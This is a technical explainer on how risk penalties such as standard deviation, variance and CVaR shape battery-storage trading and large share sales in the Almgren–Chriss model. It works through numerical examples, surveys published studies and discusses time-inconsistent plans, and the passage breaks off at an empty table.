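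Das and Schlüter use a similar penalty for a customer who must meet a fixed demand for electricity as cheaply as possible. The customer can buy electricity when it needs it or use energy it bought earlier and stored. The penalty applies to direct purchases, to purchases for the battery and to discharging the battery. Suppose the customer needs 1 MWh in the evening. Ignoring losses, buying it then has a penalised cost of 90 + 30λ. Buying it in the morning and storing it has a penalised cost of 40 + 10λ for the purchase plus 30λ for the discharge, or 40 + 40λ in total. A customer with λ above 5 would leave the battery empty and pay the evening price, which is both higher on average and more uncertain. The discharge should carry no penalty, because a customer who uses stored energy no longer depends on the evening price.

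### Planning again as the day goes on

Das and Schlüter fix the schedule for all 24 hours at once. An operator who trades during the day can replan every hour with the current price known, so the current hour carries no penalty. In the running example, suppose the operator sees the morning price of €40 before deciding whether to buy. The noon sale now scores 30 − 10λ and the evening sale scores 50 − 30λ. The evening sale is still better if λ is below 1, but the noon sale remains worthwhile until λ reaches 3, twice the previous limit.

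At noon the operator plans again. Suppose the price is €70, as forecast, and the evening forecast is still €90. The operator sells immediately if λ times the evening σ is more than €20. If σ is still €30, it sells for any λ above 0.67, so an operator with λ = 0.8 sells at noon although it had planned in the morning to wait. If news during the morning has reduced σ to €15, the threshold for λ rises to 1.33, and an operator with λ = 1.1 that had planned to sell at noon now waits for the evening.

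Forecast errors usually grow with how far ahead the hour is, so the penalty is lowest for trades the operator can make now, which can lead it to buy too early. Suppose electricity costs €50 now and the forecast for five hours later is €40, with a σ of €15. With λ = 1, the later purchase is scored as if it cost €55, so the operator buys now and the battery is already full when the cheaper hour arrives.

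Yurdakul and Billimoria (2022), in *Risk-Averse Self-Scheduling of Storage in Decentralized Markets*, found this behaviour in a simulation with Australian prices. The battery operator re-plans every half-hour to maximise expected profit minus β times the CVaR of its charging costs, here the average cost in the worst 5% of scenarios. The scenarios come from past differences between the market operator's advance prices and the final ones. These differences tend to be larger for later periods.

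One simulation used a 450 MWh battery in Victoria and the advance prices for 12 June 2022, three days before the market operator suspended the national market. The risk-neutral operator did not charge until the eleventh half-hour, when the price was low. The risk-averse operator, with β = 0.4, charged at full power in the first two half-hours, when the price was higher. Its battery was full by the twelfth, so it could not buy in the next two half-hours, when prices were near their lowest of the day and the risk-neutral operator stored 195 MWh. The risk-averse operator sold nothing when the advance price later rose more than sevenfold to A$481 per MWh. During a price spike near the end of the day, the risk-neutral operator sold 176.5 MWh more.

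Yurdakul and Billimoria conclude that batteries that fail to respond to high prices may be managing risk rather than malfunctioning. But part of the effect comes from the form of the penalty. If the operator knew every price in advance, the CVaR of the charging cost would equal the charging cost, so the objective would still count each purchase at 1 + β times its price. With β = 0.4 and 85% efficiency each way, a trade would then be worthwhile only if the selling price were at least about 94% above the buying price, compared with 38% for a risk-neutral operator. This markup helps explain why the risk-averse battery trades less, but not why it charges early, because a markup proportional to price favours the cheapest hours.

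A battery operates differently when the current price is unknown. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (2024) describes a program that learns by trial and error to trade at imbalance prices, which apply to differences between the electricity a firm has scheduled and the amount it delivers or uses. These prices can end up far from their forecasts. When the training includes a penalty based on value-at-risk, the program charges only at lower forecast prices, because the actual price could be high. It also stays idle more often and saves energy when the battery is low, so that it can sell if the price is high.

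Re-planning also complicates the link between caution and profit. In *Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems*, Patrón, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit CVaR instead of penalising it. They simulated one week, re-planning a 50 MWh battery's schedule each day. The expected loss was about €2,600 without a limit and €900 with the tightest limit tested. As they note, planning more cautiously each day does not necessarily make the whole week more cautious. One week is too short to show that limits generally raise profit.

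### Battery size and profit when the penalty is on the worst cases

Studies of storage often measure risk by CVaR. *A Stochastic Mean-CVaR Framework for BESS Multi-Market Bidding Strategies* (2026) models a battery that trades a day ahead and also earns money by keeping capacity in reserve for the grid. With a larger weight on CVaR, the operator gives up some profit to reduce extreme losses.

A larger battery is normally worth more because it can move more energy from cheap hours to expensive ones. Yurdakul and Billimoria tested this by varying the capacity of an 8 MWh battery in South Australia from 4 to 24 MWh, on a day with seven price peaks and troughs. At 8 MWh, the battery responded to all seven when β was 0 or 0.1, but charged and discharged only once when β was 0.4. Extra capacity generally increased expected profit when β was low, but when β was above 0.2, expected profit stopped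 rising beyond a certain size. An investor who assumes risk-neutral operation could therefore pay too much for a large battery. Chancelier and colleagues also find that a battery's value depends on its user's risk preferences as well as its physical characteristics.

For a plant that needs energy, caution can make more storage worthwhile. Patrón and colleagues modelled a plant that makes hydrogen from electricity to supply an iron furnace at a constant rate. Under the tightest feasible limit on worst-case operating costs, the best hydrogen store was almost four times as large, and the expected total cost rose by only about 1.5%. The furnace needs hydrogen however expensive electricity becomes, so a large store reduces the plant's exposure to high prices. A battery that only buys and sells electricity has no such demand to meet, and it can avoid the price risk of each purchase by staying idle.

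Patrón and colleagues also planned a full year of trading for their 50 MWh battery, with limits on the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios.

| Limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios | Expected annual profit |
|---|---|
| None (the loss is €1.25 million) | €4.467 million |
| €1.00 million | €4.465 million |
| €0.50 million | €4.424 million |
| €0.25 million | €4.343 million |
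| Zero | €4.112 million |

Lowering the worst-case loss from €1.25 million to €0.50 million costs about 1% of expected profit. Removing the last €0.25 million costs another €231,000, and the total reduction in profit is 8%. When no loss is allowed, the battery stays empty for long periods and charges only when the price gap is large enough across most scenarios. The size of the original loss is puzzling, because these figures are for an operator that learns the year's prices at the start and could always avoid a loss by leaving the battery idle. If the operator learns the prices only after about half a year, profit falls by 11% instead of 8%.

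*Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* finds an even smaller cost with Californian prices. Its objective gives a weight of 0.7 to expected revenue and 0.3 to the average revenue in the worst 5% of scenarios. This is the same as multiplying the probability of each of the worst scenarios by 6.7 and that of each of the others by 0.7. For a 32 MWh battery that starts the day empty, expected revenue falls from $2,405 to $2,287, or just under 5%, and the average in the worst 5% of scenarios rises from a loss of $188 to a gain of $533. Each dollar of expected revenue given up improves the worst-case average by about $6.

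This battery keeps trading, unlike the penalised battery in the running example. It still charges to full before the evening and empties by the end of it, and the penalty mainly changes the prices at which it offers to sell. It offers part of its energy at lower prices, which makes a sale likely on most days, and the rest at very high prices in case of a spike. The operator in Das and Schlüter's model fixes its quantities in advance, so it can reduce its penalty only by trading less or at different times. The Californian result may be somewhat optimistic, because the model requires the battery to stay within its storage limits only on average across the scenarios. In an individual scenario, it could sell more energy than it holds.

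## The standard deviation of each price and of the whole profit

Penalising each hour's standard deviation (σ) separately can give a larger penalty than penalising the σ of the day's profit. In the running example, the price has a σ of €10 in the morning and €30 in the evening. If an operator buys in the morning and sells in the evening, Das and Schlüter's method penalises the plan by λ times the sum, €40. The profit would have a σ of €40 only if the two prices were perfectly negatively correlated. Electricity prices usually move together, so an operator who pays more than forecast in the morning tends to earn more than forecast in the evening, and much of the error cancels.

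### Buying and selling with correlated errors

To find the σ of the whole profit, the operator needs the covariance of every pair of prices, which is the correlation between their errors multiplied by both σs. If the correlation between any two hours is 0.5, the covariance of the morning and evening prices is 0.5 × 10 × 30 = 150. The covariance matrix Σ lists the covariances for all pairs, with each hour's variance on the diagonal.

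| | Morning | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Noon | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Evening | 150 | 150 | 900 |

Let n be the list of net sales, positive in hours when the operator sells and negative when it buys. Then

σ of profit = √(n′Σn).

The standard deviation of the whole profit is the square root of a sum in which each entry in the table is multiplied by the net sales in its row's hour and in its column's hour. If the operator buys in one hour and sells in the other, the two net sales have opposite signs, so a positive covariance lowers the total. Buying 1 MWh in the morning and selling it in the evening gives a variance of 100 + 900 − 150 − 150 = 700 and a σ of about €26.5. Selling at noon instead gives a variance of 100 + 100 − 50 − 50 = 100 and a σ of €10, half the €20 that the hourly method penalises. Hirsch and Ziel give the same formula for a battery with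 energy losses, although they first print a plus sign before the covariance term and later the correct minus sign.

With a penalty on the standard deviation of the total profit, the evening sale scores 50 − 26.5λ and the noon sale 30 − 10λ. The operator switches to noon when λ reaches about 1.22 instead of 1, and stops trading when λ reaches 3 instead of 1.5. The next table gives these thresholds for other correlations between the buying and selling prices, assuming the operator sells everything at one time.

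| Penalty on | Correlation | σ, evening trade | σ, noon trade | Switch to noon at λ = | Stop trading at λ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hour | Ignored | €40 | €20 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Total profit | 0 | €31.6 | €14.1 | 1.14 | 2.12 |
| Total profit | 0.5 | €26.5 | €10 | 1.22 | 3.00 |
| Total profit | 0.8 | €22.8 | €6.3 | 1.21 | 4.74 |

The hourly penalty overstates the risk even when the errors are independent, because independent errors partly offset each other. The overstatement is largest for trades between hours with similar σs, where positively correlated errors cancel most. A smaller λ cannot correct this for every trade. At a correlation of 0.5, halving λ would give the right penalty for the noon trade but too small a penalty for the evening trade.

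The total penalty also gives the operator a reason to spread its sales. With λ = 1, the noon sale, the evening sale and any mix of the two all score 10 under the hourly penalty. Under the total penalty, the noon sale scores 20, the evening sale scores 23.5, and selling half at each time scores 25, with an expected profit of €40 and a σ of €15. An operator that can split its sales starts moving energy from evening to noon when λ passes about 0.81. It moves more as λ rises, and stops trading when λ reaches about 3.3.

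For someone who only sells, positive correlation between prices raises the risk. If a wind farm sells 1 MWh at noon and 1 MWh in the evening, and the two prices have a correlation of 0.5, the σ of its profit is about €36. That is fairly close to the €40 from adding the two hourly σs, which would be exact at a correlation of 1. The hourly penalty is therefore a better approximation for producers, or for customers who only buy, than for batteries.

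### Two worst cases

The hourly penalty also has an interpretation without probabilities. Suppose each price may lie anywhere within λσ of its forecast, whatever the other prices do, and the operator wants the highest profit it can guarantee. For any schedule, the worst outcome is that every purchase costs λσ more than forecast and every sale earns λσ less. The guaranteed profit is

forecast profit − λ × (σ × quantity traded, added up over all hours),

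which is the hourly objective. Robust optimisation, the field that plans for the worst case within a stated set of possibilities, calls this set a box. *Can robust optimization offer improved portfolio performance?* (2019) derives the same kind of penalty for investors who are unsure of each share's expected return. It subtracts this penalty in addition to one on the variance of the whole portfolio, so the box covers errors in the estimated averages and the variance covers ordinary price movements.

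The total penalty is the worst case over an ellipsoid. Let e be the list of forecast errors, and suppose the operator considers only errors for which

e′Σ⁻¹e ≤ λ²,

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The left-hand side measures how unusual a combination of errors is, given their σs and correlations. The worst case then follows in three steps:

1. Write the errors as e = Lz, where L is a matrix with LL′ = Σ. The condition on e then means that the list z has a length of at most λ, where length is the square root of the sum of squares.
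2. The errors change the profit by n′e, which equals (L′n)′z.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is never below minus the length of L′n times the length of z, and it reaches that value when the two lists point in opposite directions. The worst change is therefore −λ times the length of L′n, which is −λ√(n′Σn).

*A scenario-based framework for supply planning under uncertainty* (2016) uses the same inequality for a firm that does not know its buying costs. The table shows the worst prices in both sets for λ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

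| Trade | Set | Morning price | Selling price | Worst profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Box | €50.0 | €60.0 | €10.0 |
| Evening | Ellipsoid | €38.1 | €61.7 | €23.5 |
| Noon | Box | €50.0 | €60.0 | €10.0 |
| Noon | Ellipsoid | €45.0 | €65.0 | €20.0 |

In the ellipsoid's worst case for the evening trade, the morning price is slightly below forecast, because a very low evening price usually comes with a somewhat low morning price. The box allows a morning price of €50 together with an evening price of €60, but at a correlation of 0.5, the ellipsoid contains that combination only if λ is at least 2.

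A box is reasonable when the operator trusts the σ of each price but knows little about how the errors are correlated. The hourly penalty is a cautious bound because the sum of the hourly σs is the largest σ the profit could have under any correlations. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) recommends a box containing every possible value when the decision-maker needs complete protection, and smaller sets when that is too pessimistic. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on engineering structures, finds boxes generally over-conservative because they ignore correlation.

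The ellipsoid suits an operator who cares about the day's total profit and has enough data to estimate the covariances. For a 24-hour day, that means estimating 276 correlations as well as 24 standard deviations. The problem is no longer a linear programme, but standard solvers can still handle it.

A budget set is a compromise in which each price can still move by up to λσ, but the moves, as fractions of those limits, can add up to no more than a chosen total. If the total is 1, the evening trade's penalty is 30λ and the noon trade's is 10λ, so the operator switches to noon at λ = 1 and stops trading at λ = 3. The problem remains a linear programme.

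Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared an ellipsoid with a budget set for an investor choosing among ten share and bond indices, using 300 months of returns. On the returns used for planning, the ellipsoid came close to the best possible trade-off between expected return and the chance of a loss, while the budget set was typically too cautious. Multiplying every return by a random factor between 0.98 and 1.02 made the ellipsoid's portfolios substantially worse but hardly affected the budget set's. This was a single random trial, though they describe the result as typical. An operator with poor estimates of the covariances may thus do better with a cruder set.

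### The length of a step

Adding standard deviations also makes the penalty depend on how finely the model divides time. Suppose a trader holds electricity for later delivery, and the change in its value over a day has a σ of €24. If the hourly changes are independent and have equal variance, each has a variance of 576/24 = 24 and a σ of about €4.90.

| Steps in the day | σ per step | Sum of the σs | Sum of the variances |
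|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €24.00 | €24 | 576 |
| 24 (hourly) | €4.90 | €118 | 576 |
| 96 (quarter-hourly) | €2.45 | €235 | 576 |

Suppose the trader expects to gain €50 by holding for the day and uses λ = 0.5. With one daily step, the score is 50 − 12 = 38, so the trader holds. With hourly steps it is 50 − 59 = −9, so the trader sells at once, although the risk is the same.

Pelsser (2011), in *Time-Consistent Actuarial Valuations*, analysed this problem for insurance premiums, where the insurer adds a multiple of σ to the expected claim. Making a step four times shorter reduces the expected change to a quarter but σ only to a half, so as the steps get shorter, the penalty becomes much larger than the expected change. Pelsser therefore multiplies the weight by the square root of the step length. In the example, the trader would use a weight of about 0.2λ for each hour or 0.1λ for each quarter-hour,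 and the total penalty for the day would be 24λ either way.

This makes the penalty independent of the step length, but it still grows too fast with the holding period. Over four independent days the scaled penalties add up to 96λ, while the σ of the four-day change is only €48. The variances of these days add up correctly, since 4 × 576 = 2,304, which is 48². A variance penalty also needs no rescaling when the steps get shorter. If the movements are correlated, however, the trader also has to include the covariances between steps.

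The hourly penalty on battery trades can grow in the same way. Europe's coupled day-ahead market recently switched to quarter-hourly trading, so an operator who sells 1 MWh evenly over an hour sells 0.25 MWh at each of four prices. If the four forecast errors are always identical, each with a σ of €10, the penalty remains 10λ. If they are independent and the average price for the hour still has a σ of €10, each quarter-hour price has a σ of €20, and the penalty doubles to 20λ. Errors in neighbouring quarter-hours are probably strongly correlated, which would keep the increase small.

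### Forecasts that ignore the link between hours

An operator can penalise the standard deviation of the whole profit only if its forecast describes how prices in different hours move together, and most published forecasts do not. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found only two earlier studies that truly modelled and evaluated this dependence for electricity prices. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Grothe, Kächele and Krüger, 2022) gives a simple method that starts from separate forecasts for the 24 hours and adds a model of the dependence between them. One use is to forecast the total cost of a customer's consumption over several hours.

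Another simple method is to keep the 24 forecast errors from each past day together. The operator adds each day's errors to today's forecast, calculates the profit of a schedule at the resulting prices, and takes the standard deviation of these profits. Each day's errors already reflect the correlations between hours, so the operator doesn't need to estimate a covariance matrix.

Hirsch and Ziel criticise trading rules that use a separate forecast for each hour because they miss the reduction in risk from positive correlation between the buying and selling prices. One such rule, which O'Connor and colleagues proposed in 2025, values purchases at a high price from the forecast distribution and sales at a low one. If the errors are normal and the rule uses the 84th percentile for purchases and the 16th for sales, it is almost exactly the hourly penalty with λ = 1.

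Hirsch and Ziel also used German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023 to compare forecasts that modelled the dependence between hours with forecasts that did not. Both kinds of forecast had the same price distribution for any given hour, so scores that check one hour at a time were the same for both. They scheduled a 10 MWh battery to maximise the average profit in the worst 10% of cases, then counted how often the actual profit fell below the forecast's 10th percentile.

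| Battery, with one cycle a day | Hours treated as independent | Dependence modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Empties in 1 hour | 24% of days | 19% of days |
| Empties in 4 hours | 25% of days | 17% of days |

These figures are the 10% target plus the excess that Hirsch and Ziel report. The caption of their table reverses the sign, which cannot be right because a rate cannot be 14 percentage points below 10%. Modelling the dependence helped, especially for the four-hour battery, but profits still fell short too often.

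Treating the hours as independent understated the risk here, probably because this battery could spread its trades over many hours. For a single purchase and sale, the same assumption overstates the risk. Suppose every price has a σ of €10, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours and 0.4 between morning and evening. For one purchase and one sale of 1 MWh, the true σ is about €11, and assuming independence gives €14. If the operator instead buys a quarter of a MWh in each of four neighbouring morning hours and sells it the same way in the evening, the true σ is about €10, but assuming independence gives only €7. This estimate is too low because the forecast errors in neighbouring hours mostly go in the same direction, so they offset each other less than independent errors would. Adding the hourly σs gives €20 in both cases, so the hourly penalty overstates the risk.

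Hirsch and Ziel also found that the forecasts with the highest profits in the more cautious settings were among those that understated risk most. One of them missed its 10% level on about a third of days. An operator who underestimates risk trades more, which raises average profit. Profit alone is therefore a poor test of a forecast meant for cautious trading.

*From electricity prices to profits* (Weron and Maciejowska, 2026) studies a 1 MWh battery that buys once and sells once a day, using German and Spanish prices with 2022 to 2024 as the test period. The operator picks the pair of hours with the highest median profit and stays idle if the forecast probability of a loss reaches a threshold. Suppose a trade has an expected profit of €5 after costs and a σ of €10. With normal errors, it loses money about 31% of the time. If the operator assumes that the errors in the two prices are independent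 and calculates a σ of €14.1, the probability rises to 36%, and a threshold of 35% wrongly stops the trade.

The next table shows three of their forecasting methods, each averaged over several lengths of past data. Quantile regression forecasts each hour separately, and Weron and Maciejowska combined the hours as if they were independent. Historical simulation and multiple split keep each day's errors together. Multiple split also repeatedly divides the past year at random into days for fitting the model and days for measuring its errors. Coverage is the share of profits that fell inside the 95% forecast range, averaged over all pairs of hours. The table gives profits as a share of the perfect-foresight profit when trading costs €40 per MWh.

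| Method | Coverage, Germany | Coverage, Spain | Profit, Germany | Profit, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 97.3% | 98.1% | 81.0% | 61.6% |
| Historical simulation | 93.6% | 94.3% | 81.4% | 60.0% |
| Multiple split | 94.7% | 95.0% | 85.5% | 67.0% |
| Point forecast only | – | – | 83.0% | 61.4% |

The profit ranges from quantile regression were too wide, although its ranges for individual prices were slightly too narrow, at about 94% coverage. Weron and Maciejowska attribute its low profits to the missing dependence. Their results support this only in part, because historical simulation preserves the dependence and earned about the same. Weron and Maciejowska also chose each method's loss threshold after seeing which one earned most in the test years, which biases the comparison with the point forecast in favour of all three methods.

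## Selling a large holding faster to avoid risk

Unlike the battery operators in the earlier examples, the owner of a million shares can move the market price by trading. A quick sale pushes the price down, while a slow sale leaves the unsold shares exposed to price changes. Almgren and Chriss (1999) built the standard model of this choice in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. Bertsimas and Lo had earlier minimised expected cost alone, which in the basic model means selling the same number of shares in every period. Adding a penalty on risk makes the seller sell more at the start.

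### The holding path

Let X be the number of shares to sell, T the deadline, x(t) the number still held at time t, and v the rate of selling. The model rests on two assumptions:

- A seller who trades at rate v receives ηv less per share than the market price, so selling for a short time dt costs ηv²·dt.
- Otherwise the market price moves at random without a trend, and each movement is independent of earlier ones. The price of one share has a variance of σ² per day, so holding x shares for a time dt adds σ²x²·dt to the variance of the total cost.

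The seller chooses the path x(t) that minimises

expected cost + (γ/2) × variance = ∫ηv² dt + (γ/2)∫σ²x² dt.

The full model also includes the bid-ask spread and a lasting fall in the price, but when trading is continuous these add the same amount to every plan that only sells. The best path then follows in three steps:

1. Change the path by a small amount h(t) that is zero at the start and at the deadline. Since v is minus the slope of x, the objective changes by ∫(2ηx′h′ + γσ²xh) dt, ignoring terms in h².
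2. Integrating by parts turns this into ∫h·(γσ²x − 2ηx″) dt.
3. At the best path, no small change can help, so the bracket must be zero at every moment. This gives x″ = κ²x, with κ² = γσ²/(2η).

The solution that starts at X and reaches zero at T is

x(t) = X·sinh(κ(T−t))/sinh(κT),

where sinh(z) is half the difference between e^z and e^−z. Almgren and Chriss multiply the variance by λ instead of γ/2, so their version has κ² ≈ λσ²/η.

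Halfway to the deadline, the seller still holds a fraction 1/(2cosh(κT/2)) of the shares, where cosh(z) is half the sum of e^z and e^−z. This is 50% when κT is zero, about 44% when it is 1, 21% when it is 3 and 5% when it is 6. Without a deadline, the holding would shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/κ days. Almgren and Chriss call 1/κ the half-life of the trade, although the seller would have sold half the shares after about 0.69/κ days.

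The size of the holding, X, appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so someone with ten million shares should sell them over the same period as someone with one million. Almgren and Chriss find this counterintuitive and trace it to the assumption that the price concession grows in proportion to the rate of selling, which makes both terms of the objective grow with the square of the holding. If large sales depress the price more than proportionally, a larger holding should be sold over a longer period.

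### The price of the first and last reductions in risk

In Almgren and Chriss's example, a seller holds one million shares at $50 each and must sell them in five daily sales. The share price has a daily standard deviation (σ) of $0.95. For every 1% of normal daily trading volume that the seller trades, the price they receive falls by 12.5 cents, the size of the bid-ask spread. Normal volume is 5 million shares a day, so selling 200,000 in a day costs 50 cents a share. These inputs and the model's formulas for daily sales give the following points on the frontier.

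| Variance weight γ (per dollar) | Sold on day 1 | Expected cost | σ of cost | Cost of removing $1 of σ, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $0.66 million | $1.04 million | – |
| 0.0000002 | 24% | $0.67 million | $0.96 million | $0.10 |
| 0.000002 | 46% | $0.91 million | $0.60 million | $0.67 |
| 0.000004 | 57% | $1.14 million | $0.45 million | $1.49 |
| Everything on day 1 | 100% | $2.56 million | $0 | $3.16 |

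The first reductions in risk add little to the expected cost. Moving from equal daily sales to the second row adds about $7,600 and lowers σ by $79,000. Equal sales have the lowest expected cost, so small departures from them barely raise it, while σ falls at a steady rate. Almgren and Chriss conclude that it never makes sense to be strictly risk-neutral. This holds for a seller who gives risk any weight, but a fund that sells hundreds of such holdings a year, with largely independent results, could still reasonably choose equal sales.

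The last reductions in σ are expensive. Going from the fourth row to an immediate sale removes $0.45 million of σ but costs $1.42 million. The zero σ in the last row depends on how the model divides time, because each day's sale is priced at the previous day's close, less the seller's own effect on the price.

The third row is Almgren and Chriss's main case. It has a κ of about 0.6 per day and a κT of about 3.

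They also asked how much the seller gains from predicting price changes. If the price rises by 2 cents a day on average, the seller should sell slightly more slowly, as if aiming to keep a small number of shares until near the deadline. The 1999 text puts this number at 1,100, but its inputs and its table of parameters both give about 11,000. Allowing for the trend gains the seller at most about $1,100 over the five days. If successive ten-minute price changes are correlated, a seller who adjusts to them gains between $19 and $2,571 a day, depending on how strong the correlation is and how easily the shares trade. These gains do not grow with the size of the holding, so they matter less for large holdings.

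### Replacing variance with standard deviation

Almgren and Chriss also considered a seller who minimises value-at-risk, here the cost that the sale exceeds only 5% of the time. If costs follow a normal distribution, this is

expected cost + 1.645 × σ of cost,

so the penalty weight λ is 1.645. As in the single-decision examples, this seller makes the same choice as one with a variance weight of

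γ = λ/(σ of the remaining cost).

On the first day, the remaining cost is the whole cost, which under the best plan in the example has an expected value of $1.08 million and a σ of $0.485 million. The matching γ is therefore about 0.0000034, and a seller with that variance weight would choose the same plan that day.

The two sellers' plans diverge when they plan again on the second day, each with 457,000 shares left. The original plan's remaining σ is only about $218,000, so for the seller who penalises standard deviation, the matching γ has more than doubled. A higher γ leads that seller to sell faster, which reduces the remaining σ and raises γ again. γ eventually settles at about 0.000024, seven times its original value.

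| Shares left at the end of | Original plan, and variance penalty with daily re-planning | Standard-deviation penalty with daily re-planning |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 457,000 | 457,000 |
| Day 2 | 207,000 | 71,000 |
| Day 3 | 92,000 | 0 |
| Day 4 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Day 5 | 0 | 0 |

The seller who re-plans with a standard-deviation penalty finishes in three days. As forecast on the first morning, this raises the expected cost to $1.25 million and lowers σ only to $0.44 million. The cost that the sale has a 5% chance of exceeding rises from $1.88 million to $1.98 million. That is about $100,000 above the minimum, even though the seller tries to minimise this figure every day.

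In the single-decision examples, the same square root meant that a new trade added less to σ when the firm already held other risk. On the first morning, the risk of the later days is combined with the large risk of the first night, so each extra dollar of later risk adds little to the total σ. By the second morning the first night's price change is known, so the later risk is no longer combined with it, and the same λ penalises the later risk more heavily. Plans abandoned for this reason are called time-inconsistent.

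The variance penalty avoids the problem because variances of independent price changes add up. What happened on the first night is a separate term that later sales cannot change. The path formula gives the same result. A seller who re-plans at time s with x(s) shares left chooses

x(s)·sinh(κ(T−t))/sinh(κ(T−s)),

and substituting the original formula for x(s) gives back the original path. This requires γ, the volatility and the price impact to stay the same, and past price changes to carry no information about future ones. If an earnings announcement may change the volatility, for example, Almgren and Chriss's seller follows one path until the announcement and then chooses another according to the outcome.

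Almgren and Chriss regarded the changing plan as a flaw of value-at-risk, and left open how to measure risk in problems that unfold over time. They saw one advantage in value-at-risk, that large holdings sell proportionally more slowly. This happens because doubling the holding doubles the penalty on σ but quadruples the cost of moving the price. With λ at 1.645, the seller in the example sells 54% of a million shares on the first day, but only about 38% of two million. A seller with 329,000 shares or fewer sells everything at once, which is why the re-planning seller with 71,000 shares left finishes on the third day.

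### Letting the pace depend on the price

*Mean-Variance Optimal Adaptive Execution* (Lorenz and Almgren, 2011) shows that a seller can gain from watching the price, even though re-planning never changes the path under the variance penalty. The seller fixes a rule on the first morning that sets each sale according to the price changes so far, and follows it to the end. The best rule is to sell faster after the price rises and more slowly after it falls. After a rise, the seller spends part of the gain on a quicker, more expensive sale. High costs then tend to follow gains, which narrows the spread of the total cost.

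They computed the best rules with 50 trading periods, letting the seller react only to whether the price had risen or fallen in each period. The next table compares these rules with fixed paths with the same variance. All figures are multiples of the expected cost of selling equal amounts in each period.

| σ of cost | Expected cost, fixed path | Expected cost, price-dependent rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
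| 2.45 | 1.68 | 1.52 | 10% |
| 1.79 | 2.96 | 2.27 | 23% |
| 1.10 | 7.00 | 3.92 | 44% |
| 0.66 | 13.00 | 7.09 | 45% |

The savings depend on how much the sale moves the price compared with how much the price moves by itself. Lorenz and Almgren measure this ratio by μ = ηX/(σT^1.5), which is 0.15 in the table and about 0.24 in the 1999 example. As μ approaches zero, the rule's advantage disappears.

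Lorenz and Almgren write that all the price-dependent rules are strictly preferable to the fixed paths, but their simulations show an exception. In the first row of the table, the seller's cost exceeds 5.85 in 5% of cases with the rule, compared with 5.70 with the fixed path. In the second row, the rule is better by this measure but worse in the most extreme 1% of cases. In the last two rows, it is better throughout. The rule also works only if the seller keeps to it, because a seller who re-plans with the same γ will ignore past gains and return to the fixed path.

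Brigo and Piat (2016), in *Static vs adapted optimal execution strategies in two benchmark trading models*, found almost no benefit from reacting to prices. Their seller has one day to sell a million shares at $100 each, with daily volatility of 1.89%. The best price-dependent strategy improved the objective by 0.0000245%, or about $23 on a sale of roughly $95 million. With a week to sell, the improvement was about 0.01%, and even with daily volatility of 100% it was below 0.1%. Brigo and Piat take this as indirect support for fixed paths in the Almgren–Chriss model.

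That conclusion goes too far, because their model penalises risk differently. It adds up a penalty on the value of the shares the seller holds at each moment, much like summing each step's standard deviation. Lorenz and Almgren's savings come from letting a gain in the morning offset a high cost in the afternoon, which this penalty does not allow. *Robust Strategies for Optimal Order Execution in the Almgren-Chriss Framework* (2012) shows that the best selling path under this penalty does not depend on the price's volatility, so the seller has to account for volatility when choosing the penalty's weight. With a very large weight, Brigo and Piat's seller sells more than the whole holding and buys the excess back before the deadline.

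Traders who want to react to prices can also change the risk measure. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) replaces the variance with the average cost in the worst cases, and notes that most practitioners already use strategies that adapt to the market.

### Recent versions of the model

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, penalise the variance of each step's profit or loss. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. An earlier reinforcement learning method compared the result of every step with a single average for the whole period. This suits some hedging problems but distorts a large sale, because selling quickly costs most at the start. In the third row of the frontier table, the price impact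 of the seller's own trades costs about $525,000 on the first day and $10,000 on the last. The seller knows this pattern in advance, so it is not a risk, but the earlier method would penalise it. Cacciamani and colleagues instead give each step its own target. In their test on the Almgren–Chriss model, the best path changes from equal sales to a single immediate sale as the weight on risk rises. For a fixed path with independent price changes, their penalty adds up to the variance of the total cost, apart from any discounting, so this result agrees with the original formula.

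The original objective is also still used to compare results. *FlowOE* (2025), which trains a program to imitate several trading strategies, ranks the results by expected cost plus a weight times the variance of that cost.

Almgren and Chriss assumed that the seller accepts the prices buyers currently offer. Many traders instead post an offer at a slightly higher price and wait for a buyer, which adds uncertainty about when the shares will sell. *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact* (2026) models a seller who does this, quoting closer to the market price when many shares remain. In its simulations, the median path of shares held is "remarkably close" to the Almgren–Chriss path.

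## Why a plan that was best at the start is later abandoned

The share seller who penalised standard deviation and planned again each morning finished a five-day sale in three days, regardless of the price. The seller's original plan was time-inconsistent, meaning that it was best at the start but the same criterion, applied later, selected a different plan. A risk-neutral decision-maker never has this problem. If the best plan for the day includes selling at noon whenever the price is above €80, selling is still best if the price at noon is €85. At every point, the rest of a risk-neutral plan is the best plan for the remaining time. This property is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, and planners rely on it when they solve long problems backwards from the last step.

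### A free euro left on the table

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The decision-maker can stop with nothing or accept a reward that is equally likely to be €0 or €1. After accepting, they see the result and can then take a further €1 for certain or leave it.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis looked for the highest expected total with no variance. A decision-maker who forgets the first reward can avoid variance only by stopping. One who remembers it can always end with €1 by taking the second reward only after a first reward of €0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis used this example to show that good policies may need to depend on the rewards so far. If the objective is expected total − λσ, the same example shows how a plan becomes inconsistent.

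| Plan | Possible totals | Expected total | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
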